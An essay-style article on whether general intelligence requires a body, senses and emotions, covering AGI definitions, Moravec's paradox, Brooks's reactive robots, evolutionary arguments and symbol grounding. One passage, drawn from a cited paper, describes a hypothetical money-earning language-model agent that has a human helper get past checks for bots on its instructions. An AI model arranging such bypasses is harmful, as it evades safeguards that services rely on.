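# Whether general intelligence needs senses, emotions and a moving body

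## The claim and what its terms mean

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. People have it, and many researchers think other animals have a good share of it. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind have long disagreed about whether a machine could have it without a body. The dispute grew sharper when language models arrived. These are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training in following instructions and solving problems. They have no body, and they do a wide range of work that used to require an educated person.

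The embodiment requirement is the claim that general intelligence requires integrated sensory, emotional and motor systems. Its supporters hold that animals have general intelligence because these systems work together, and that a machine without them will not become general however much computation it gets. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, that senses its surroundings and acts on them in a continuous loop. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) defend the sensory and motor part of the claim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that matches people in all areas. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which draws on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a generally intelligent agent needs a body, though a body may not be enough. Emotion plays a smaller part in both papers.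 Tan and Jaiswal leave it out of their case, and Fellous and colleagues think artificial emotions could guide and improve present algorithms, which is a much weaker claim than that general intelligence requires them.

The other side treats thinking as information processing, which can run on any suitable hardware. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that a thinking machine needs grounding, a connection between its symbols and the things they stand for, but that a purely digital environment can supply it.

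### The argument

Spelled out in full, the case for the embodiment requirement runs as follows.

1. Every undisputed general intelligence is an animal with senses, feelings and the power to move.
2. The generality of these animals depends on those systems working together.
3. What holds for animals here holds for any general intelligence.
4. Machines lack such systems and will not have them soon.

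Therefore machines will stay narrow for now, however many human tasks they take over.

The conclusion is compatible with a great deal of automation. An economy could hand over one task after another to narrow expert machines, which equal or beat people in a limited range of tasks but cannot carry that skill outside it. The conclusion also applies only for a limited time, so someone who accepts all four premises can still expect general machines in twenty years, from laboratories that give robots senses, feelings and limbs.

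As Fellous and colleagues point out, the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is weak evidence that intelligence needs a body, because these agents are all animals, made of living cells and shaped by natural selection, and a survey of them cannot show which of their shared features matters. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a practising lawyer, treats human intelligence as a sample of one. To get around this problem, it counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail to acquire competence across some non-trivial class of domains. This is the right test, but it is hard to apply to bodies, because the only candidates for general intelligence without a body are the machines whose intelligence is in dispute.

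The claim that animals' generality depends on sensing, feeling and moving in combination is empirical, and it goes further than saying that animals do all three. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) say they think the highest human achievements required invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness as well as language. They credit many animals with all of these except complex language, and say that chatbots lack a body and, apparently, awareness. Such a list records what successful creatures have, but finding out whether losing one item would impair the others requires studying people, animals and machines that lack it.

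The step from animals to every possible general intelligence has the least direct support. Ma and Narayanan reject it. They argue instead that staying alive is a hard, long-running goal in a changing world, and that any goal of comparable difficulty would call for intelligence, with or without a body. To answer them, a defender needs a reason why a bodiless system must fail. The argument from evolution, which the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec made famous, is one attempt to give such a reason. Another comes from Tan and Jaiswal, who argue that language is only an interpretation of reality and leaves most of it out. "Pork belly can be eaten" holds only under assumptions about cooking, cleanliness, allergies and religious custom. Explanations of when a banana is ripe ultimately depend on somebody having eaten bananas of that shade. And a planner cannot find a feasible path through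 a building without knowing about headroom and the load a floor will bear. These are good examples of what text omits, but they show only that the planner needs information about bodies, not that it must have one. Cameras or a good simulator might supply much of what is missing.

### How the machines learn

Whether machines lack integrated senses, emotions and movement depends on the kind of machine. Three kinds matter most, and each builds on the one before.

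A language model is first pretrained on a vast body of text, which engineers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that did come next more probable. Mathematically, this lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. After trillions of such adjustments, the model continues text fluently. Further training turns it into an assistant. In this stage it is trained to imitate example answers, people or other models rate its replies, and it is trained on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Fellous and colleagues stress that the resulting model has only two time scales, a long and expensive pretraining and then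 fast use that doesn't change the weights, whereas animals learn over seconds, hours and years. Text in a session can still change the model's behaviour during that session.

A vision-language model also takes images or video as input. A second network converts patches of an image into lists of numbers in the same format the language model uses for its tokens. The combined system trains on images paired with text, then on questions about images.

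A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on records of robots at work, often with a person steering. These records include the camera images, the instruction and the commands sent to the motors. The model learns to output the next short run of commands. On a real robot, it takes in new images after the robot moves, and this cycle repeats several times a second.

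A language model has neither senses nor limbs, though the people who wrote its training text had both. A vision-language model has a kind of sight, but someone else usually points the camera. A vision-language-action model controlling a robot senses and acts in a continuous loop, so it counts as embodied. None of these standard designs includes homeostasis, the keeping of internal quantities such as temperature or energy within the range needed to survive, which some theories treat as the basis of emotion. As a description of present machines, the fourth premise is therefore right about emotion but only partly right about senses and movement.

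### What "requires" could mean

Writers on embodiment use "requires" in at least four ways. If a physicist breaks her neck at forty and can no longer move her arms or legs, is she still a general intelligence? She still sees, hears, speaks and has feelings, but she has lost most of her power to act on the world and much of the sensation from her body.

If the requirement is true by definition, because bodily skill is part of what "general intelligence" means, then she lost some of her general intelligence in the accident, even if her physics is unaffected. Most people would find that conclusion absurd, which counts against the definition. It would be fair to say that she lost some animal-level generality, which is the ability of an animal to find its way, learn, and handle unforeseen situations in a changing physical world, since she cannot cross a field unaided. Her case shows that general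 intelligence and animal-level generality are different, and an argument that switches between them will go wrong.

On a constitutive reading, the body is part of what thinking is. Paralysis should then impair a woman's thinking, and the more of her body is paralyzed, the worse the impairment should be. This prediction can be tested. A defender can soften it by pointing out that she still moves her eyes and face and that her brain still regulates her heartbeat and temperature. Each of these points makes paralysis weaker evidence against the view, but also reduces how much of a body a machine would need.

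On a causal reading, a person needs a body to learn to think, through a childhood of grasping, crawling and falling over, but can later lose much of it and remain fully general. A person who had never moved at all would test this reading. For machines, the causal reading is much more permissive than the other reading, because a network's weights are easy to copy, while what a person learns in childhood can't be copied into someone else. One robot or simulated creature could learn with a body, and a million servers could then run the resulting network without one.

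Lastly, "requires" may mean only that giving a system a body is the easiest way to engineer general intelligence. This is a claim about engineering difficulty and has no bearing on the physicist. It could be true even if every stronger reading were false, and it would still matter to anyone forecasting which laboratories will succeed.

The published arguments move between these readings. Tan and Jaiswal first argue that general-purpose robots need embodied intelligence, which is nearly true by definition and which they call perhaps the least interesting of their arguments. Their remarks about the gaps in language concern learning. Their main thesis is that, because there is no accepted test for AGI, researchers will believe in it only when a robot copes for a long time in live, uncontrolled surroundings. They may well be right about how opinion would shift, but that is a separate question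 from what a system needs in order to think. Fellous and colleagues write of moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which they allow language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. The wording sounds constitutive, but most of the reasons they give, such as richer experience and more meaningful rewards, are about development or engineering.

### What counts as general

The other slippery word is "general". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down a collection of psychologists' definitions to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a formula:

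$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and produces the next action. An environment, μ, is a rule that answers each action with a new observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1. The environment's complexity, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 30 bits about one in a billion. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of all the weighted rewards.

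Legg and Hutter note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low. It gets a high reward in one environment of small weight and little elsewhere, so a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought reward would outrank it. They are unsure how well people would do, because so much of the brain serves the human sense organs. The formula gives bodies no special standing. Agent and environment exchange only symbols, and one of the agents they mention is "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". The weights also favour simple environments so strongly that an agent could score well and still be helpless in a forest. None of this rules out the causal reading, since only systems that have had a body might ever reach a high Υ.

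One known problem with the formula is that nobody can compute K exactly. Another is that its ranking of agents can change with the reference computer used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

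Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a different complaint. Developers can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, so skill proves little. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. He measures that last quantity as the share of a sufficient solution that the best solution to the training cases does not already supply:

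$$GD = \frac{H(\mathit{Sol} \mid \mathit{TrainSol})}{H(\mathit{Sol})}$$

*Sol* is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, *TrainSol* is the shortest program that gets a perfect score in training, and H is the length of the shortest description. If *TrainSol* also does well enough on the test, the difficulty is zero.

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a training algorithm for games is an intelligent system, and the frozen network it produces for one game is a skill program. A chess engine is also a product of intelligence, much of which belonged to its programmers. He treats generality as a matter of degree and relative to a scope. Even people are specialists, since they are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points but bad at finding the longest. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly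 treats a robot's generality as relative to a stated scope, a performance standard and a budget. Chollet sets aside bodily reflexes such as the infant's grasp as too specific to be of interest, unless the goal is to build an artificial human body. He keeps four kinds of innate knowledge, about objects, agents, numbers and space, and uses them as the basis for the abstract puzzles that later led to ARC-AGI-3.

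Two further definitions measure systems against human adults. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "competent" general system on this scale reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" the 90th, and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo is a virtuoso but narrow. Systems of about 2024 were only "emerging" AGI, though that grade is weak evidence about their successors. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical abilities add to a system's generality on this scale but are not required for it.

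Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further and exclude motor skill and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. One version of that map has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement and psychomotor skill. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 57 per cent, and both got zero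 for storing new long-term memories. How meaningful these scores are depends on the choice of domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing measures miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

How much the choice matters becomes plain from *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same theory of abilities and gives sensory and motor ability half the weight:

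$$G = 0.5 \times (\text{mean cognitive score}) + 0.5 \times (\text{sensorimotor score})$$

A text-only machine with full marks in every cognitive domain could score at most 0.5 here. The two scores are based on nearly the same psychology and differ because of the weights chosen.

Fellous and colleagues describe intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. Animals easily meet this definition. The crow is a good test case because New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects, and Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that the crow family solves problems about as well as chimpanzees do. The table applies the five main definitions to a crow, a chess engine, a language model and the paralysed physicist. The chess engine's low mark under Legg and Hutter's definition, the "narrow" and "emerging" labels and the percentages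 for language models are published judgements. The other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | Crow | Chess engine | Language model | Paralysed physicist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Some generality, amount unknown | Very low | Some generality, amount unknown | As before the injury, given a way to signal |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill | General within a crow's scope | A skill program, which does not learn | A matter of degree; its huge training data count against it | As before the injury |
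| Morris and colleagues: share of skilled adults matched | Fails most of the tasks | Narrow, at a very high level | General, "emerging" in about 2024 | General |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: battery of ten domains | Near zero | Near zero | 27% (GPT-4), 57% (GPT-5) | A few points lower than before |
| Fellous and colleagues: adaptive behaviour of an organism | General | Not general | "Simulated" generality at most | General, with help to survive |

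The physicist loses a few points under Hendrycks and colleagues because their battery, though it has no motor-skill domain, includes some tasks that require movement. Its speed domain includes two reaction-time tests, writing speed and "pointer fluency", for which one sample task is drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Each of these four items is worth one point, and she might recover some of those points by using a voice or eye-tracking interface.

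The chess engine is narrow or worse in every row and the physicist does well in every row, but the crow and the language model change places depending on the definition. The four-premise argument therefore has force only if it uses the same definition throughout. Anyone who counts animals under a broad definition and then concludes that machines cannot match an educated adult has switched definitions partway through. If the standard is an educated adult, no animal except humans counts as general, and the claim about undisputed cases rests on a single species. Under the adaptive-behaviour definition, other animals count too, but a language model is not general simply because it is not an organism that survives and reproduces, so we cannot infer from the conclusion which jobs it will do.

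### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan draw four properties of intelligence from five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's: motivation, the ability to predict signals, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They count any agent with all four as intelligent, then ask whether each property needs grounding and whether it needs a body.

Prediction needs neither grounding nor embodiment, and they cite language models as proof, since the statistics of text were enough to produce fluent language. Motivation needs grounding, because an agent with a goal must rank some states of the world above others, and symbols that refer only to other symbols contain no such ranking. Causality needs interaction, because the agent has to act, see what changes, and act again in an environment with consistent rules. Learning from experience needs a way to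 value outcomes and a way to move towards better ones, and programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both inside a computer. Since three of the four properties require grounding and none requires a body, they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

They imagine a language model with tools, files for memory and the whole internet as its environment. A person asks it to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares the returns and drops whatever doesn't make money. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past checks for bots, but acts only on the agent's instructions, and all the ideas must come from the agent. This occasional help doesn't disqualify the agent, since the physicist also gets things done by telling others what to do.

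Of the several objections a critic could make, the best is that the definition doesn't require breadth. A program that learns chess by playing itself has a goal, makes predictions, learns the effects of its moves and improves with experience, but only at chess. By the four properties it has a strong claim to be intelligent, yet it is a standard example of a narrow expert machine. Legg and Hutter's definition included breadth in the words "a wide range of environments", but Ma and Narayanan dropped it when they reduced five definitions to four properties. They defend the claim that intelligence needs no body, but the embodiment requirement is about general intelligence.

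Someone who thinks emotion is necessary will object earlier in the argument. Ma and Narayanan class affect, consciousness and setting one's own goals as human properties, not properties of intelligence itself, and add that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. But the two sides disagree about whether a system without feelings can achieve varied goals effectively, and a definition cannot settle that. The argument also doesn't show that one bodiless system can have all the properties of intelligence at a high level, only that each can exist in some bodiless system, and the embodiment requirement is a claim about these properties working together.

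Their first answer is that an agent that lives on the internet can do without physical intuition, the feel for how objects fall, slide and break, because intelligence means mastery of one's own environment. This works for the money-making agent, but it will not satisfy anyone whose idea of generality includes the physical world. It also makes generality rather easy to achieve, since each agent is judged by how it does in its own environment.

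Part of the disagreement is over what "embodiment" means. Ma and Narayanan define it as spatial presence in the physical world. Fellous and colleagues also count a simulated system if it has a body with physical constraints, acts on its own and keeps an identity over time. A generally intelligent simulated creature that met these conditions would be embodied only under the second definition, so it could support both papers' positions.

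The two sides are even closer if the claim is read as one about engineering. Ma and Narayanan respond to the objection that digital environments carry too little information by arguing that this limit is practical, not theoretical. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to build. They also grant that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, but only very inefficiently, and that embodied experience may be the only practical way to get it.

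## The argument from evolution and early robots

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford gave their computers cameras and mechanical arms. Programs that only reasoned were already about as good as college freshmen, but the best robot programs could spend hours finding and picking up a few blocks on a table. They often failed completely, and a six-month-old baby easily outdid them. Hans Moravec describes this gap in his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, and the argument from evolution began as an attempt to explain it.

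### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer do as well as an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

He explained this by how long each skill has had to evolve. Natural selection has been improving the senses and muscles of animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The older skills feel easy because they are so refined that they run without conscious effort. Reasoning feels hard because people are new to it and not very good at it. It is therefore much easier for an engineer to build a machine that matches people at reasoning than one that matches them at walking across a cluttered room.

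Moravec added that reasoning is only a thin veneer on human thought, and that it works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. This conflicts with his separate claim that reasoning is not intrinsically difficult. If that claim is right, a computer might reason without a body, which is roughly what the early reasoning programs seemed to show. Only the claim that reasoning depends on sensory and motor knowledge supports the view that intelligence needs a body, and Moravec's evidence for it came from people.

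Part of the gap arises simply because brains are badly suited to arithmetic. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that even if computers soon automated most informational work, people would still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport. He also points out that a computer does arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, whereas human calculation is laborious. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent years working out 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. A computer produced more than a billion digits in 1989. This comparison doesn't establish whether arithmetic needs a brain with a body.

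Critics also doubt that the pattern is real. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it a myth in 1983. More recently, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which will turn out to be hard. Nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and few researchers persist with tasks that look hopeless for both. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, and anyone who looks only at those will conclude that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

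The evolutionary explanation also gets some cases wrong. By the mid-2010s, programs could label the objects in photographs about as well as people, some years before any program could write a coherent essay. The explanation predicts the opposite order, because recognising objects by sight is ancient and writing essays is recent. Moravec's defenders can correctly reply that labelling photographs is a small part of what an animal does with its eyes. But this reply makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster would need to know in advance which part of an old skill was the hard part.

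### Brooks's version

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued from the timeline of evolution. He dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, mammals to 250 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million and humans to 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old and expert knowledge a few hundred. Some of his dates have since been revised, but the outline is sound. He inferred from it that language, problem solving and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined this essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce.

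Time is a poor measure of difficulty, though. On Brooks's own figures, nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before there were any fish. If time measured difficulty, the hard part of intelligence would have been the living cell, not perception or movement. Counting only from the first fish supports Brooks better, since about 97 per cent of that time had passed before the predecessors of the great apes appeared. But natural selection does not work towards reasoning, so the same figure is compatible with the opposite theory, that reasoning is so difficult, or so rarely useful enough to justify a large brain, that half a billion years of animal life hardly produced it.

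The speed of the last stage also has a rival explanation. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) notes that culture passes on information much faster than genes do. Once people had language, they could store facts, teach techniques and learn from other people's mistakes, so their abilities grew quickly. This could happen even if reasoning is not simple.

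Brooks considered the argument that symbols were the key invention, so researchers could skip the long early stages and start with symbols. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots built his way. Much of his case therefore depends on how the robots performed.

### How Allen worked

The standard approach at the time was to treat intelligence as operations on symbols. A perception system turns the scene into a description, such as a box, a banana and the fact that one is above the other. A central program then reasons about the description and sends commands to the motors. Brooks objected that the right description depends on the task. A list of boxes and bananas is enough for a monkey that has to reach the fruit, but it doesn't help in judging whether the bananas are rotten.

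His alternative was to connect sensing directly to action and have the robot sense the world whenever it needed information. "The world is its own best model", he wrote, because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. He called the resulting design the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour. Engineers build and debug the lowest layer, then add another on top without changing the first. Each layer is a network of finite state machines, simple devices that switch between a few states when a message arrives or a timer runs out.

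Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, used sonar to measure distances to objects and odometry to estimate how far it had travelled, based on how much its wheels had turned. Its control program had three layers and ran on a separate computer.

**Avoiding.** The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, and added up the pushes:

$$\vec{F} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{u}_i}{d_i^{\,2}}$$

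Here $d_i$ is the distance to the object behind echo *i*, and $\hat{u}_i$ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it. The formula leaves out a constant that sets the overall strength. An object one metre away pushes four times as hard as one at two metres. If the total force was large enough, the robot moved in the direction of $\vec{F}$. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it while it was driving forward. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody came near, then scurried away without hitting anything.

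The next layer made the robot wander by generating a random heading about every ten seconds. It added this heading to the avoiding layer's push away from obstacles and sent the sum to the motors in place of the avoiding layer's own output. A wire from the higher layer joined a wire in the lower one, and each message on it briefly blocked and replaced the lower layer's messages. Brooks called this suppression. In a later version, the block lasted only two clock ticks, less than a tenth of a second on most of the robots, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. The avoiding layer still helped steer the robot because its push was part of the sum, and the stopping reflex worked as before.

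The top layer made Allen explore. It used the sonar to find a distant place and generated a heading towards it, which suppressed the random heading. Allen added this new heading to the push from the obstacles, as it had with the random one, so it often went somewhere other than where the top layer was steering it. The top layer received no information about those obstacles, but it used the odometry to work out where the robot had actually gone and sent a corrected heading.

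This system has no central model. Its finite state machines cannot read one another's internal states, and they share no memory in which a map or a list of objects could be kept up to date. If someone moves a chair, the sonar returns a different echo, but there is no stored description of the room to correct.

### From insects to Cog

The robots that followed were impressive for their time and hardware. Herbert wandered around offices at MIT and took empty drink cans from people's desks. A laser guided it to a can, where it stopped. The arm began to move when sensors on the wheels detected that the robot was standing still, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed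 people by their body heat, though no part of its control system contained a model of even one leg.

Another robot, Toto, matters most to the argument because it had a map. When Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a small part of its network came to represent that place and linked to the parts for neighbouring places. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button, and activity spread from the goal through these links to the robot's present position. So the design allowed internal models, as long as they were not central.

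Kirsh granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no thought, but argued that reactive control has limits and that adding more of it would not produce concepts. Having the concept *red*, he held, means recognising what red things have in common and being able to consider that other things, such as an apple or a tin of paint, might be red too. A robot that finds drink cans by a red streak and a shiny round edge has no such concept, and its skill will not carry over to coffee cups. Its designers can add a layer for cups, but they, rather than the robot, will have noticed what cans and cups have in common.

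Kirsh's best example is making tea. Pouring and stirring may well be reactive, since the cup and spoon are there to guide the hand. But the person making the tea also has to bring enough cups for the guests in the other room and stack the tray so that it stays stable on the way there. Nothing visible in the kitchen determines how to do either. He made the same point about wants. A household robot of the Brooks kind would open the refrigerator and choose something according to its strongest current need. It could not give up a dreary breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, because that means comparing the food in front of it with a meal that does not yet exist.

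Brooks had already answered complaints of this form. He wrote that nobody objects that a medical program cannot climb mountains, and that an elephant has an intelligence worth studying even though it does not play chess. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it doesn't explain how the programme would get from robots that handle cans to robots that use concepts. Brooks acknowledged the gap and listed four problems that his approach had to solve soon: getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, combining information from several senses, automating the construction of behaviours, and automating the construction of the connections between them. His colleagues had designed every layer by hand, and much of what the approach still lacked was learning.

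In the 1990s Brooks went straight from building insect-like robots to building a humanoid one. He and Lynn Andrea Stein built Cog, which had a face, arms and many sensors. The team hoped that Cog would learn how its actions and sensations were related, and would pick up common sense from experience as a child does. It never came close to human-level behaviour, and by 2003 all development had stopped. The blog Artificial Human Companions quotes Brooks as telling an audience in 2016 that "Not much progress was made", and takes this as a verdict on the movement he had started. Brooks was much more successful commercially as a co-founder of iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner put a simple mobile robot into millions of homes.

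Cog's failure and Kirsh's argument both weigh against the idea that a body and reactive control are enough for general intelligence, but not against the embodiment requirement, which is only that a body is necessary. Kirsh argued that intelligence needs concepts in addition to the robots' skills, so a supporter of the requirement can accept everything he wrote. Cog's failure is also hard to interpret, because the learning methods and computers of the 1990s were so weak that even a good plan might have failed.

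### One evolutionary history

A later version of the argument relies on learning instead of hand-built layers. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test. A machine passes Turing's original test if people who exchange text with it cannot tell it from a human being. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to interact with the physical world as skilfully as the living animal does. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Zador and his colleagues wanted to move attention from language and games to the abilities that all animals share, which they trace back through 500 million years of evolution. They expected machines with those abilities to be a better foundation for human-level intelligence. The test is a clear and demanding research target, but it adds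 little to Brooks's dates as evidence about what intelligence requires.

Fellous and colleagues, who hypothesise that a body is necessary but may not be sufficient, also appeal to evolution. They see a clear continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behaviour of people. For chimpanzees the continuity is one of descent, but octopuses evolved their cleverness separately from us. The last ancestor we share with them was probably a small worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago.

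Large brains and flexible behaviour evolved several times, in octopuses, birds and mammals, and each time in an animal that moves about. This is evidence that the link between intelligence and bodies is not just an accident that every later animal inherited, even though all life on Earth has a single history. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, Moravec (1980) observed that, with few exceptions, the only natural systems with abilities like those AI aims for are large mobile animals. His later essay *Robots That Rove* gives rough nerve-cell counts: about a hundred in animals that stay fixed in one place, a million in the cleverest insects and a hundred billion in animals whose behaviour is nearly human.

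Even if intelligence evolved separately several times, always in animals with bodies, that would not show that it requires a body. In 1800, every known powered flyer flapped its wings, although birds, bats and insects had evolved flight separately. Aeroplanes later flew without flapping. Evolution had produced flapping each time because muscles can pull a wing up and down but cannot easily spin a propeller. Natural selection is similarly limited in the minds it can produce, because it acts only on things that feed, survive and reproduce, and on Earth all of these have bodies. It could not have produced a mind without a body, however easy one might be to build.

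The comparison with aircraft has weaknesses. A survey of flying animals in 1800 would have found that they all had wings and all flapped them, but aeroplanes kept only the wings. People needed a theory of lift to tell which feature was necessary, since studying more birds would only have turned up both again. The vision scientist David Marr made a related point in 1982 when he compared studying perception through nerve cells alone to studying flight through feathers alone. We have no theory of intelligence as good as aerodynamics, so the comparison leaves open whether a body is necessary for intelligence, as wings are for aeroplanes, or dispensable, like flapping. Aeroplanes are also much less versatile than birds. None of them can land on a twig, find its own fuel and repair its own wing, and someone who takes animals as the standard for general intelligence may say that this versatility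 is what the debate is about.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short memo probably by John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, is one of the earliest replies to Moravec. It rejects the argument that AI should use neural networks because animals have them. Animal minds evolved, and engineers can use some designs that evolution can't. The objection was sound, yet neural networks turned out to be the way forward. Animals can suggest which designs are worth trying, even when they are bad evidence that those designs are necessary.

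Some modern supporters define embodiment so broadly that evolution provides little evidence that intelligence needs it. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) repeat that all known forms of intelligence are embodied and argue that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards general intelligence. But they count as embodied anything that can perceive its environment, interact with it and learn from it, including a router that adapts to network traffic. They also expect that language models may become embodied agents "within a symbolic realm" if they turn into personal assistants that keep learning from their users. General intelligence may well require embodiment in this sense, but fish and apes are no longer evidence for that, because evolution produced bodies of a different kind.

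### Reasoning before movement

Language models are the clearest challenge to the order that Brooks described. They write, program and solve mathematical problems, yet they have never had to move around or stay alive. If reasoning were simple only for a system that could already move around and stay alive, it should have been very hard for them.

Moravec expected that it would be easier to make machines perform like adults on tests than to give them the skills of a one-year-old, and that informational work would be automated before physical work. Language models fit both expectations, but they count against his further claim that reasoning works only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it.

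One way to defend the order is to deny that these systems reason. Wallis (2026) does this in *LLMs and the ZPD*, drawing on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children learn to think with symbols by interacting with adults. Before that, on Wallis's account, toddlers think much as cats and lizards do, by recalling what usually came next. He illustrates this with a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a maze. The robot stores sequences of the behaviours that were available and the ones it carried out, such as going west when it could also have gone east or eaten. To decide what to do, it finds a stored sequence that ended in eating and takes the next step. It has no map and no goal, though an observer might well think it was planning a route. Wallis believes language models work in the same way. When one plays chess, he argues, it is completing a familiar kind of performance, and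 the text it handles stands for moves, not for pieces on a board. If he is right, language models have only the early, animal kind of thinking, and reasoning with symbols still comes later.

The maze shows that completing sequences can look like planning in one simple case, but it doesn't show that this is all a language model does. Wallis infers a good deal from the form of the text, which is only the network's input and output. A network trained on lists of moves might still keep track of the board internally, and finding out would require examining its internal activity. If completing sequences is enough to write a working program or find a correct proof, then it can do things that people thought needed reasoning, and calling it sequence completion doesn't change that. Wallis also locates meaning in the relationship between an agent and its environment, and treats ChatGPT as an agent in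 a social environment, so his position doesn't require a moving body.

A better defence is that language models learned to reason from text written by people with senses and limbs. The order therefore held for the whole lineage, from fish to apes to human writers to machines trained on their writing. This is very likely true, but it requires bodies only of the people who wrote the text, and they already had them. A laboratory that trains a model on their writing does not need to repeat the 500 million years of evolution, unless some of what evolution produced in that time never got into the text.

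## Whether thinking needs senses

Writers leave out much of what they see, hear and feel, so a system that learns only from their words may miss something that thinking depends on. The best-known version of this worry is in Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which uses the example of a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese.

The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every character is defined by other characters that she can't read. He thought this would be difficult but not hopeless for an English speaker, because scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in much the same way, using a language they already had and their knowledge of the world. He thought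 a learner with no other language and no experience of the world could never work out what any character meant.

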